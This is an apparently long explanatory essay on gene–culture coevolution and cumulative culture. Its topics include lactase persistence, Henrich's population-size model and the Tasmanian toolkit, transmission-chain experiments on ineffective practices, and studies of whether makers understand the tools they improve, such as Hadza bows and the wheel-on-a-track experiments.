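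*Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (2022) combined data on nearly 7,000 animal fat residues from pottery with ancient DNA from almost 1,800 people. The earliest milk residues come from north-western Anatolia in the seventh millennium BC, and cheese-making in northern Europe dates back to the sixth. The earliest known person with the European variant for lactase persistence lived around 4700–4600 BC. The variant became reasonably common only in about 2000 BC, at least four thousand years after the first milk residues.

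These dates show the order of events but not how quickly the cultural solution arose and spread. Milk fat in a pot is evidence of dairying, but it doesn't show when people first soured their milk or how long neighboring villages took to copy them.

The spread of the genetic solution is easier to time. *Low Prevalence of Lactase Persistence in Bronze Age Europe*, by Joachim Burger and colleagues, examines men who died in a battle around 1200 BC in the Tollense valley, in what is now northern Germany. BBC Science Focus' *Lactose tolerance spread rapidly through Europe, warrior bones reveal* reports that about one in eight of them carried the variant for lactase persistence, a trait that around 90% of people in the area have today. No more than about 120 generations separate the two groups. The paper estimates that the variant gave an advantage of 6% per generation over the last 3,000 years.

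Other estimates differ widely. Across all the regions in the 2022 study, the advantage comes out at only 1.1–1.7%, though for the British Isles it could be anywhere from 1 to 6.3%. *Distinguishing between Selective Sweeps from Standing Variation and from a De Novo Mutation* uses the DNA of living Finns and arrives at 2.5%, with a range of uncertainty from 0.3 to 19%. It also cites an older estimate of 9–19% by Bersaglieri and colleagues. The method of the worked example converts each advantage into a rough time for the variant to rise from 1% of gene copies to half of them, with generations of 28 years:

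| Estimate | Advantage per generation | Time from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 study, all regions | 1.1–1.7% | 7,600–11,700 years |
| 2022 study, British Isles | 1–6.3% | 2,000–12,900 years |
| Tollense study | 6% | 2,100 years |
| Finnish DNA | 2.5% (central estimate) | 5,100 years |
| Bersaglieri and colleagues | 9–19% | 700–1,400 years |

Part of the disagreement may reflect real differences in the strength of selection across places and periods. In at least one region, selection had produced most of the rise in lactase persistence by the Middle Ages. *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele* puts persistence in medieval Germany at 72%, close to the level in Germany and Austria today.

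Fermentation did not make lactase persistence unnecessary. The 2022 study found no sign that selection was strongest where people used most milk, as it should have been if the variant spread because people who could drink fresh milk were better fed. The amount of milk fat in pots explained the spread of the variant no better than constant selection did. Compared with constant selection, the ancient DNA was 689 times as probable if selection followed booms and busts in population, which the researchers used as a sign of famine, and 284 times as probable if it followed settlement density, a sign of exposure to disease.

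They suggest that diarrhoea is a nuisance to a healthy adult but can kill one who is starving or already ill. People are also more likely to drink fresh milk once other food has run out. If this is right, the cultural solution worked well enough in ordinary years but failed in the worst ones, when selection on genes was strongest. The explanation remains tentative because population swings and settlement density are only indirect measures of hunger and infection. But it fits present-day Britain, where famine is rare and about 92% of the volunteers without the variant drink milk.

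Dairying is widespread on the Mongolian steppe, although lactose tolerance has never been common there (Callaway, 2022, *How Humans' Ability to Digest Milk Evolved from Famine and Disease*). Researchers are still trying to explain how people there manage without the genetic adaptation.

### Whether culture now solves problems before genes can

Waring and Wood argue that culture is replacing genes as the main way people adapt. In their account, genes first built the capacity for culture, and the two then evolved together, as dairying and lactase persistence did. They believe humanity recently entered a stage of "cultural preemption", in which new practices deal with problems before selection has time to change any genes. Their examples include caesarean sections, wisdom tooth removal, and lactase pills for people who can't digest milk. The University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major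 shift in human evolution, new theory proposes* adds eyeglasses.

Waring and Wood's argument depends on culture changing faster than genes. When a new practice clashes with human biology, another practice will usually resolve the clash before genetic change can, so people come to depend more on culture and less on genetic adaptation. Waring and Wood expect this process to reinforce itself. Since hospitals and food systems belong to whole societies, they also expect people's survival to depend increasingly on the groups they live in.

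They propose to track the shift with an index,

*T*ₚ = *η*²(culture) / [*η*²(culture) + *η*²(genes)]

where each *η*² is the share of the differences between people that culture or genes explain. A value near 0 would mean that genes explain nearly all of what the two explain together, and a value near 1 that culture does. Waring and Wood calculate no value for humanity, and they accept that genes still have a very large influence on human traits.

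A low score on the index could also mean either that culture had failed or that it had succeeded for everyone. If everyone who needed glasses had them, for example, glasses would explain none of the remaining differences in eyesight. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* acknowledges that some researchers may not accept the wider claim that culture now bypasses genetic evolution, but expects them to agree that culture was crucial to human history.

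Dairying also shows how culture can create genetic selection. Before people kept animals for milk, a variant that let adults digest lactose was of little use. Biologists call this two-way influence gene–culture coevolution. Another example is the sickle-cell variant, which partly protects people with one copy against malaria but causes a dangerous anaemia in people with two. Fogarty and Otto describe how slash-and-burn farming changed the vegetation and soil so that water collected in pools, which brought people into closer contact with malaria-carrying mosquitoes. The variant then became more common despite the anaemia.

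Richerson and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these effects. In environments similar to those a population is already adapted to, culture weakens selection on genes by making small biological differences matter less. But culture also lets people survive in places and ways of life to which their bodies are poorly suited, where selection has more to act on. People who left tropical Africa for colder parts of Eurasia relied first on clothing, shelter and fire, and their descendants later evolved heavier builds and lighter skin.

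The largest study of ancient human DNA suggests that selection of this kind was widespread. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over 18,000 years. They looked for genetic variants whose frequency rose or fell more consistently than migration and chance would explain, and found strong evidence of selection in 479 regions of the genome. Selection on immune traits and traits related to the heart and metabolism was stronger in the Bronze Age than before farming. New diets, larger populations and life beside domestic animals are plausible reasons, though the study can't separate their effects.

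A favored variant typically had an advantage of only 0.86% per generation. At that rate, it needs about 15,000 years to rise from 1% to half of all copies, which is longer than farming has existed. Most genetic responses to a farming life may therefore be unfinished, and conditions can change before they finish. One variant that greatly increases the risk of tuberculosis rose from almost zero to about 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3%, perhaps because different diseases had become common.

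This evidence does not directly refute Waring and Wood, because their final stage is recent and most of the ancient DNA comes from before modern medicine. It does count against the simple view that culture replaced selection on genes. During the last ten thousand years, culture changed faster than genes and probably also strengthened selection on them. Even a practice that relaxes selection changes the genes of the next generation. In Waring and Wood's own example, caesarean sections save women who would once have died in childbirth, and this makes their daughters more likely to need the operation.

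Genetic selection and cultural evolution have both changed the harm done by coeliac disease, in which gluten from wheat and some other cereals damages the gut. Akbari and colleagues found that a variant that greatly raises the risk of the disease rose in frequency from almost zero to about 20% in the past 4,000 years, probably because it helped people resist some infection. Selection was therefore making more people vulnerable to a staple food while farmers kept growing it. Gluten-free food, one of Waring and Wood's examples of preemption, now lets people with the disease avoid the harm, but it doesn't remove the variant.

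## How cultural gains are kept and how they are lost

How long a practice lasts depends on copying fidelity, or how accurately it passes from one person to another. A practice that spreads quickly can still be lost if each copy is worse than the last. Cells copy DNA almost perfectly, but an apprentice can forget a step, misjudge a material or never see a crucial part of the job.

If each master of a craft teaches one apprentice, who learns it properly with probability *p*, the craft is passed on successfully an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) times before the first failure. That average is 9 when *p* is 90%, 19 when it is 95%, and 99 when it is 99%. If every master teaches two apprentices, the craft can survive a single failure. Only about one such line of teaching in 81 eventually dies out when *p* is 90%, but all of them do when *p* is 50% or less.

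Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, simulated how a population's whole repertoire of practices changes. The population started with two of ten possible basic traits and went through 5,000 events. In each event it invented another basic trait, combined two traits, modified one or lost one, and it tended to lose the less useful traits first. A lower share of losses represented higher fidelity. Complex repertoires developed only when losses made up at most half of all events, and they grew much larger when that share fell from 50% to 40%. The loss rate alone explained 75% of the variation in their measure of cumulative culture. The rate of combination explained 30%, and the rate of inventing basic traits had no significant effect.

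The threshold of one half follows partly from the simulation's design, since a repertoire that loses traits more often than it gains them cannot grow for long. Lewis and Laland therefore repeated the simulation with rates that varied independently, and loss still mattered most. The threshold differs in other models. In the simulation in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, culture accumulates reliably only when fidelity is above about 85%, or close to 100% if most individuals start out learning alone. When Lewis and Laland wrote, no one had measured the fidelity of different kinds of social learning, so these figures could not be compared with real ones.

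Some tools also require less faithful copying than others. Derex notes that people can improve simple objects over generations without seeing how anyone makes them, as long as the finished object reveals the method. People can see the shape of a finished pot, for example, but not how hot the fire was.

### Henrich's model

A population can keep a skill even if almost every learner ends up worse than the teacher. Henrich (2004) showed how in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, using a model in which *N* learners all copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most end up less skilled than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment. Henrich describes their results with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The most common result is α below the skill of the person copied, and β measures how widely the results spread.

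In a Gumbel distribution, the average lies 0.577β above the peak, and the best of *N* results lies on average β(0.577 + ln *N*) above it. The best person in a generation therefore exceeds the average by β ln *N*. The average learner who copies that person falls short by α − 0.577β. Subtracting the loss from the gain gives the change in average skill per generation:

Δ*z* = β ln *N* − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

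With a single learner, ln *N* is zero and only the copying loss remains. More learners make it likelier that somebody does exceptionally well, and the next generation copies that person. The skill holds steady when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

*N*\* = *e*^(α/β − 0.577)

A skill with α/β = 7 needs about 616 learners, and a harder one with α/β = 9 needs about 4,550. The table gives the change in average skill per generation, in units of β.

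| Learners | Easier skill (α/β = 7) | Harder skill (α/β = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | −1.1 | −3.1 |
| 1,000 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| 5,000 | +2.1 | +0.1 |

If the number of learners falls from 5,000 to 1,000, people keep improving the easier skill, though more slowly, while the harder one deteriorates. Henrich expects them to end up with a simpler substitute that they can copy well enough. The model also implies that it helps when learners make different mistakes, because if everyone makes the same mistake, β is small and the next generation has nobody better to copy.

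No one finds and copies the best person every time, so Henrich considered a population in which people do so only a fraction *p* of the time and otherwise copy their parents. In his equation, this multiplies the rate of every gain or loss by *p* and leaves the threshold unchanged. But *p* also multiplies the copying loss, so the equation assumes that children copy their parents with no average loss. If children lose as much skill as other learners do, and the spread of skill stays the same, copying the best person only half the time raises the threshold for the easier skill from 616 learners to about 380,000. The true figure would be lower, since skill would vary more among people who learn from different parents, but the threshold is clearly more sensitive to who copies whom than Henrich's version suggests.

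### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain the small toolkit of Aboriginal Tasmanians. People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, Aboriginal Tasmanians had only about 24 items in their toolkit. Mainland Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, nets and sewn bark canoes.

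Part of this difference seems to have come from loss. Tasmanians were making bone tools at least 18,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared from the record about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones had disappeared a few centuries earlier, and later Tasmanians refused the fish that Europeans offered them. Stone tools, meanwhile, improved slightly. Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact and calculates that 800 to 1,000 people could have been learning any one craft, since men and women did different work, which is enough people for the easier skill in the table but far too few for the harder one.

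Several archaeologists have argued that the Tasmanians had no use for what they gave up, because fishing was not worth the effort where seals and seabirds were plentiful, or because grease kept people warmer than clothes. In reply, Henrich compares them with the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, who lived in a similar but colder climate and hunted similar animals. The Fuegians used fishing nets, barbed spears, bows, sewn capes and bark canoes with paddles. They were also at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and in contact with larger groups to the north. Climate is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern of losses, but the comparison can't separate the effect of population size from that of contact.

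Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, object that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. The fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals, as another archaeologist has suggested, and there is no direct evidence that Tasmanians ever had many of the other missing tools. Bone points are also easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. In Henrich's model, the hardest skills should be lost first, yet long after abandoning bone points, Tasmanians were still weaving baskets, building waterproof shelters and performing a large repertoire of songs and dances, all of which seem harder to learn.

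Some of the bone tools were probably used to make warm clothing, so the lost skill may have been tailoring, which is much harder than sharpening a bone. That is plausible, but the clothes have not survived. *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a reply by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, leaves Tasmania for a separate paper and argues that little in the theory depends on it. The loss of bone tools is well established, but its cause is not, and the history of one island can't settle the matter.

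### Population size elsewhere

Oceania has more cases, and its populations are easier to tell apart because the sea separates them. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten island societies' tools for getting food from the sea. Larger populations had more kinds of tool and more complicated ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, while Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Hawaii therefore had about 250 times as many people but only five and a half times as many kinds of tool. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) reports the same tendency among 40 groups of farmers and herders.

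Among hunter-gatherers, most of the evidence links complex toolkits to environmental risk rather than population size. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size against at least one other explanation. Only the two on food producers supported population size. In four of the others, toolkits were more complex where the environment was riskier, for example where food was more likely to run out, and population size made no detectable difference. *Expanding the causal menu* likewise reports that risk predicts hunter-gatherers' toolkits better than population density does.

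Henrich and colleagues dispute the count of six negative studies, saying that three use the same or very similar data and another contains no test. They also object that the model concerns the number of people who learn from one another, while the studies used census figures for groups that often had extensive contact with their neighbours. A band of 300 that regularly meets ten similar bands may draw on 3,000 people's experience. This is a fair reading of the model, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute unless somebody measures contact separately.

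The two sides also disagree about how people in small societies learn. Vaesen and colleagues point out that the effect of population size disappears if people copy only their parents or the majority, and they cite field studies in which most learning was from parents. Henrich and colleagues interpret the same studies differently. They note that Aka foragers in central Africa say they learned most skills from their parents, but that young men learn hunting from great elephant hunters. They argue that children start with their parents' methods and switch when they meet someone more skilled, which is more likely to happen in a larger population. This seems to describe the Aka better than learning only from parents or only from experts, though it includes no figure for how often people switch.

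Even a solid correlation between population size and tool complexity would not show which causes which, since better tools can feed more people. Larger societies also have more specialists. A full-time smith gets more practice than a farmer who forges a blade twice a year, so specialisation could produce more complicated tools even though fewer people learn each craft. Vaesen and colleagues note that neither of the two supportive studies controlled for specialisation.

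Experiments can avoid these problems because the experimenter sets the group size. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues assigned players of a computer game to groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Everyone first saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, which earned more but was easier to get wrong. Over repeated rounds, players could see how well others in their group had done and choose whom to copy. The larger groups improved their tools more often and were more likely to keep both. Small groups often lost the net for good and fell back on the arrowhead.

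This is the pattern Henrich proposed for Tasmania, and it appeared without anyone having to copy the best player. Other laboratory experiments had similar results, except one that found no effect of group size, perhaps because its task was too easy. The experiments show that shrinking a group can destroy a skill. But a group of two is smaller than any real society, and the players had minutes to learn while Tasmanians had years, so archaeologists can't use the results to determine whether 1,000 learners were too few to preserve the skill of sewing a cloak.

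Contact between groups may matter as much as their size. Creanza, Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *Greater than the sum of its parts*, simulated a connected population of 50 that came to hold about 40,000 tools. When they split it into two isolated halves, the total was about 8,000. The size of the gap depends heavily on their assumption that every combination of two major inventions is useful. Their finding that the pattern of contact matters is more robust. A rare visitor sets off a burst of new combinations that the population then gradually loses, while regular visits raise the number of tools it can keep.

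However, constant contact isn't always best. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reports more accumulation in larger groups and in partially connected ones. If everyone copies the same early success, nobody develops alternatives that could later be combined with it.

### The time it takes to learn what is already known

Accurate copying in a large population creates a different problem, because each generation has more to learn. Alex Mesoudi simulated this in 2011 with people who had limited time to learn over a lifetime. As knowledge accumulated, they spent more of that time learning what others already knew and had less left for adding to it. Growth slowed until knowledge reached a ceiling, which was higher in larger populations.

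Suppose that people have 40 years to divide between study and new work, that existing knowledge takes 10 years to learn, and that every four years of new work add one year to the next generation's studies. The first generation has 30 years for new work, the second 22.5 and the third about 17. After ten generations, fewer than two years remain for new work.

If each generation also finds a way to teach everything in 10% less time, study time levels off at about 28 years, leaving 12 years for new work. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists simpler steps, general principles that replace many separate facts, and explicit instruction as ways to teach faster. In many hunter-gatherer societies, people teach largely by letting children watch, perhaps slowing the action down. Compulsory schooling arose in response to the Industrial Revolution. Nobody knows whether teaching generally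 improves fast enough to keep pace with knowledge, and the answer probably differs between fields.

People can also divide up the knowledge so that no one has to learn all of it. This saves time but leaves fewer learners in each speciality, which in Henrich's model makes a difficult skill easier to lose. Specialists' extra practice may compensate by reducing the copying loss. A society with a thousand potters can have a few who make only glazes, but in a village with five potters, that speciality might be lost when one person dies.

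### Practices that convince people without working

People also keep practices that do no good. For centuries doctors bled their patients, and people in many societies have paid for divination, rain magic and protection from sorcery. Lewis and Laland's simulation shows one way this could happen. When people modify practices often but rarely lose any, poor versions accumulate alongside good ones. The simulation doesn't explain why people would prefer a poor version.

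Saral, Singh and colleagues, in *The emergence and cultural persistence of ineffective solutions*, tested one possible reason, that some useless practices look as if they ought to work. They used a transmission chain, an experiment in which each participant inherits earlier participants' solutions and tries to improve them. The 480 participants, recruited online, fed nine plants in a virtual field with up to 16 doses of nutrient. A blue dose cost 2 points, a yellow one 6 and a red one 10. The score was

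72 + (a random number from 60 to 100) × (number of plants fed) − (cost of the nutrients)

Neither the type of nutrient nor extra doses affected the harvest. The best solution was one blue dose per plant, which scored 774 on average. Participants knew that chance affected their scores but did not know the formula.

Half of the participants saw grey plants, and the others saw the same plants in colour. Some colours matched a single nutrient, and others, such as purple, matched a mixture of two. Each condition had 20 chains of four generations, with three people in each generation. Everyone played six rounds and then wrote advice. From the second generation on, participants saw the final scores and advice of the three people in the previous generation and chose one of them to learn from.

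With grey plants, the average expected score rose by about 17 points per generation. With coloured plants, it rose by fewer than 3, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The most common solution for coloured plants was to match the nutrients to the plant's colour, such as mixing red and blue for a purple plant. Of the 240 final solutions, 38 did exactly this, which cost about five times as much as the best solution and earned nothing extra.

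When choosing whom to copy, participants picked the highest scorer 78% of the time with coloured plants and 72% with grey ones. Saral and colleagues had expected people with coloured plants to pay less attention to scores. Payoff-biased copying was working, but there was less variety to copy from, because people who saw colours tried fewer different solutions and their solutions resembled one another's. Across the whole experiment, 77% of solutions were unique with grey plants, against 52% with coloured ones. The advice probably made this worse, as successive generations recommended matching the colours and sent newcomers back to the same few solutions.

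Matching was also hard to recognise as a mistake. It scored 80 points less than the best solution, but the score of a fully fed field varied by chance with a standard deviation of about 104 points per round. A player would have needed about 27 rounds with each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, and each player had six rounds in total. The chains with grey plants still improved despite the same noise, which slowed the search without stopping it. The search stopped when players had an appealing wrong idea to follow, at least for four generations. Players in a longer chain might eventually have abandoned matching. These participants may also have learned from years of video games that colours matter.

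An earlier version of the experiment hid the scores when participants chose whom to learn from. Neither group improved in that version, even with grey plants. Selective copying needs some visible sign of success and people who keep trying things that look wrong.

With many everyday techniques, it is easy to tell whether they work. A leaking boat or a badly sewn boot shows its faults within hours, and one person can compare dozens of versions in a lifetime. Medical treatments are much harder to judge. Suppose that 80% of patients with a fever recover without treatment, and that bleeding them lowers this to 75%. A healer who bleeds everyone sees three out of four recover and has good reason to feel successful. Detecting the harm by the same standard as before would take records of about 1,100 patients who had been bled and 1,100 who had not.

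Culture improves a practice much faster when its results appear soon and clearly. Where nobody can see the results, culture can still improve through the deaths of people who follow harmful practices, but that takes generations. Boats and boots should therefore improve much faster than fever cures, even among the same people.

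## Whether people understood what they improved

A boat builder can see that one hull leaks less than another without knowing why. That is enough for selective copying. Causal understanding demands more: knowing which features of a thing make it work, well enough to predict what a change would do. Many writers on cultural evolution hold that people improved their tools without understanding them, but this can mean three different things:

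- Nobody understood the whole: no one person could have worked out or explained everything that makes a kayak or a bow effective.
- The users did not understand it: the people who made and used the thing could not predict what would happen if they altered it.
- Understanding contributed nothing: the changes people tried were no better than random ones, and all the progress came from keeping those that happened to work.

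Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others. If every blacksmith who altered the American axe knew why his own small change would help, most of the improvement came from understanding, even though no smith could have designed the final axe from scratch. A cook may have no idea why a recipe is safe, even if the person who devised it knew.

### The cultural niche and the cognitive niche

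In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue that although people may be smarter than other animals, nobody is nearly smart enough to learn alone everything they need to survive in even one habitat. In their view, people inherit most of their techniques, which improve as later generations keep many small changes because they work, often without knowing how they work.

The cognitive niche view gives individual reasoning a larger role. The anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore introduced the term in 1987, and Tooby, Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker later developed it. An antelope's defences change only as fast as its genes do, while a hunter who works out how the animal flees can devise a new trap in an afternoon. Cosmides and Tooby call this ability "improvisational intelligence". On this account, people usually invent and refine a technique within one lifetime, and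 need causal understanding both to invent it and to pass it on.

The two views partly overlap. Richerson and Boyd count individual creativity among the forces that drive cultural evolution, and they acknowledge that Cosmides and Tooby do not seem to doubt that local traditions exist. But Richerson and Boyd think accumulation matters more than individual talent, and they note that even paper clips and dinner forks came after a series of inferior versions.

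The views differ most clearly in their predictions about what makers understand. If innovation requires causal understanding, skilled bow makers should know what each feature of a bow does, and people who improve a device over several generations should understand it better as it improves. If selective copying is enough, a device can improve while its makers still understand it poorly.

### Bitter manioc

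Manioc, or cassava, is a South American root crop. Its bitter varieties contain compounds that release cyanide when the root's cells break. People make them edible by grating, leaching and toasting, which let most of the poison wash out or escape as gas. A badly prepared meal can cause vomiting within hours, but Richerson and Boyd, who take the example from Henrich, note that amounts of cyanide too small to taste can also cause serious harm over the long term.

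If a cook leaves out the last stage of processing bitter manioc, she saves several hours, the food no longer tastes bitter, and nobody falls ill that week. From everything she can observe, the last stage seems a waste of time. Richerson and Boyd therefore present manioc processing as a practice that people have to maintain even when their own reasoning tells them to shorten it. Konzo, a disease that paralyses the legs, has broken out in Mozambique and the Congo among people who ate bitter manioc after drought, war or the demands of trade led them to cut the processing short.

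This is better evidence about the users of the technique than about its inventors, whose work nobody recorded. Amazonian cooks have some causal understanding, since they know that the raw juice is poisonous and boil it before using it in sauces. Removing the bitterness is also a fairly good rule, because bitter roots tend to contain more cyanide, and following it could have led people through most of the process.

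The rule cannot explain the steps that remove poison nobody can taste. People may have added those steps for other reasons, since thorough drying and toasting also produce a flour that keeps for months. Or communities that happened to process their manioc more thoroughly may have stayed healthier, so that others copied them. In either case, today's cooks would have a procedure that protects them better than their own reasoning would, but the two explanations differ greatly in how much the inventors understood.

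### Hadza bows

The Hadza of north-central Tanzania offer a better test, because they still depend on a complex tool, the bow, and researchers could question its makers. Over 95% of Hadza men own a bow, and boys start imitating their elders' bow-making at about three. Jacob Harris and Brian Wood lived with Hadza hunters for several months and, with Robert Boyd, published the results in 2021.

Harris and Wood interviewed 64 skilled bow makers, aged 15 to 77 and from five camps, about how small modifications would affect an arrow's speed or the noise of the shot (ASU News, *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies*, 2021). One question was whether a stronger pull would make the arrow faster, slower or neither. Another was about brace height, the distance between the string and the inside of the bow. A greater brace height usually slows the arrow because the string pushes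 it over a shorter distance.

The researchers compared the answers with engineering studies of bows and found that the men understood some trade-offs but not others. Some design choices seemed to follow custom, with no sign that the makers were trying to improve performance. Older men did not know significantly more than younger ones, and no group of experts stood out.

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that people must fully understand a complex tool to make it or pass it on. They also do not fit well with the idea that understanding plays no part. Harris thought makers were more likely to understand certain key features, and he did not regard the cultural and cognitive niche views as mutually exclusive.

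The lack of a correlation between age and knowledge is weaker evidence against learning from experience than it looks. A study of 64 people has at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the correlation is about 0.34 or stronger, so it could easily miss a modest gain in knowledge over a lifetime. Most Hadza men also have more than ten years' practice by the age of 15 and may already have learned whatever practice teaches. And if custom fixes the brace height, a man who always follows it never sees how a bow performs at another height.

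Living bow makers also inherited a finished design. Their ignorance of a trade-off does not prove that the people who first dealt with it were ignorant too, because a community can keep a practice after forgetting the explanation for it.

### A wheel on a track

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment that followed a design from its first version. Other researchers have since repeated and disputed it. They asked French university students in Lille to make a wheel roll down a sloping one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, giving 12⁴ = 20,736 possible arrangements.

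The wheel's speed depends on two properties, its moment of inertia and the position of its centre of mass. Moving the weights towards the axle lowers the moment of inertia, which makes the wheel easier to spin. Shifting the centre of mass upwards and towards the downhill side helps gravity start the wheel turning. The best arrangement is a compromise, because moving a weight outwards to unbalance the wheel also makes it harder to spin.

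Each of 14 chains had five participants, and each participant had five trials. Everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds. Part of each participant's pay depended on how well the next one did. After the trials, participants predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster, or that there would be no difference. Five pairs tested their understanding of inertia, and the other five tested the centre of mass.

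The average speed rose from 123.6 metres an hour on the first participants' last trial to 145.7 after five generations, against a maximum of about 154. This cut the descent from about 29 seconds to just under 25. Understanding did not rise with speed. The average score was 4.60 out of 10 in the first generation and 4.47 in the fifth, while random guessing would score 3.33.

The Lille result shows that people can improve a device considerably with little increase in understanding, but it does not rule out a small increase. The 95% interval for the change in score ran from a loss of 0.34 points per generation to a gain of 0.25, so the average could have risen by a full point along the chain.

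The participants did not search at random. Their wheels usually had the centre of mass at the axle, or above it on the downhill side, where it helps the wheel start. The experimenters concluded that the participants' intuitions had certainly sped up the improvement, but couldn't tell whether those intuitions came from innate expectations, experience with similar objects or school physics.

### What inherited theories did

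In another 14 chains, participants also passed on a written theory of up to 340 characters about what made the wheel fast. Of the 56 people who inherited one, 15 read that the weights should be near the axle, and 17 read about the centre of mass. Only 6 inherited a theory that covered both, and 18 inherited one that covered neither.

The wheels got faster at about the same rate as they had without inherited theories. Understanding again changed little, although the last participants did slightly better if they had inherited a theory. The theories most clearly affected which designs people tried. Those who read about keeping weights near the axle mostly built compact, balanced wheels, while those who read about the centre of mass moved the top and downhill weights far out.

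Compared with people who had no theory, each group understood its own property better and the other one worse, probably because its members had less varied experience. Even without a theory, people who happened to build only balanced wheels understood inertia better than the centre of mass, and the reverse was true of those who built only unbalanced ones.

With the wheel's two properties, better understanding of one roughly offset worse understanding of the other. A bow has many more properties, so a theory about one could distract its maker from the rest. The belief about matching colours in the plant experiment similarly narrowed people's search, although it was false, whereas many of the wheel theories were true but incomplete.

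Over a longer period, people can improve theories as well as tools. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* gives the hypothetical example of archers who think hawk feathers make the best arrows because hawks fly fast. A later archer realises that the feathers work because they form a spiral on the shaft, and gets a better result by twisting turkey feathers, which are easier to find and bend. The original explanation would have confined archers to hawk feathers. In the Lille experiment, a theory was passed on at most four times, which left little time for anyone to replace a misleading one.

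### Replications that found more understanding

François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon suspected that the Lille test had missed an increase in understanding. In their paper *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, they point out that "no difference" was always the wrong answer. Participants might reasonably have expected each of the three answers to be right about a third of the time. Anyone who spread their answers evenly would score at most about 6.7 out of 10, however well they understood the wheel.

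In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) therefore rebuilt the apparatus and designed two new tests of 24 questions, without the misleading answer. They also tested a control group that had never used the wheel. This time, understanding rose along with speed.

The flaw in the original test would have made an increase harder to detect, but it affected every generation, so it can't fully explain why the average stayed flat. The larger number of questions may have mattered as much, because a test of 24 questions usually measures understanding more reliably than one of ten. The Lyon team also used a steel axle instead of a wooden one, so the two groups of participants worked with slightly different wheels.

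A third team, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), used the experiment to examine the method itself in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. They divided 90 people in Gothenburg into 18 chains. Some chains followed the Lille procedure with written theories. In others, participants also explained their reasoning aloud, or passed on their two best arrangements instead of their last two. Neither change made much difference.

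The researchers used the ten pairs of wheels from Lille, without the "no difference" answer, and also graded the written theories from 0 to 4. Theory grades rose by about 0.39 points per generation over the first four generations, then fell in the fifth, perhaps because those participants knew that nobody would read what they wrote. People who built faster wheels tended to write better theories, but their scores on the ten pairs were unrelated to wheel speed or theory quality.

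Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test measured the wrong skill, because participants practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them. The same objection might apply to the Hadza interviews, since a man may shape a bow well by feel but struggle to predict the effect of a change he has never made.

The quality of the graded theories could have risen because participants copied good sentences from the previous person's theory and added to them. Speed and theory quality also both rose along the chains, which would produce some correlation even if neither influenced the other. The Gothenburg results are therefore better evidence that correct explanations can accumulate than that those explanations made the wheels faster.

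A further experiment in 2022 gave participants incomplete or degraded information about earlier solutions. This should hinder people if they improve things only by copying accurately and keeping the best versions, but if they can reason about the wheel, they should be able to reconstruct what is missing. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* reports that speed and understanding increased and that the solutions became more alike over the generations.

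The paper attributes this convergence to reasoning, but people could also converge without it by keeping whatever made the wheel faster, since the fastest arrangements resemble one another. The experiment still shows that accurate copying isn't always necessary. Trial and error can replace much of the lost information when people can see the wheel's speed within half a minute, but not when the effects are slow, as with cyanide.

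### What counts as understanding

Part of this dispute is about what "understanding" means. Heyes, in *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, describes two schools. The "California school" of Boyd, Richerson and Henrich emphasises faithful copying without much insight. The "Paris school", in which she includes Osiurak, thinks learners reconstruct and improve practices by interpreting what they see. Heyes criticises the California school for saying too little about what happens in people's minds when they copy.

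Osiurak uses "technical reasoning" to mean reasoning about physical principles, much of which people may be unable to put into words. Heyes objects that the term could mean either ordinary reasoning applied to physical objects or a special way of thinking that evolved along with tools. If it is ordinary reasoning, evidence that people use it with tools does little to explain how technology began to accumulate. *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach how to make tools* reports brain activity in a network that researchers associate with technical reasoning, but this does not settle which kind of reasoning is involved because, as Heyes notes, specialised brain areas can carry out general-purpose thinking.

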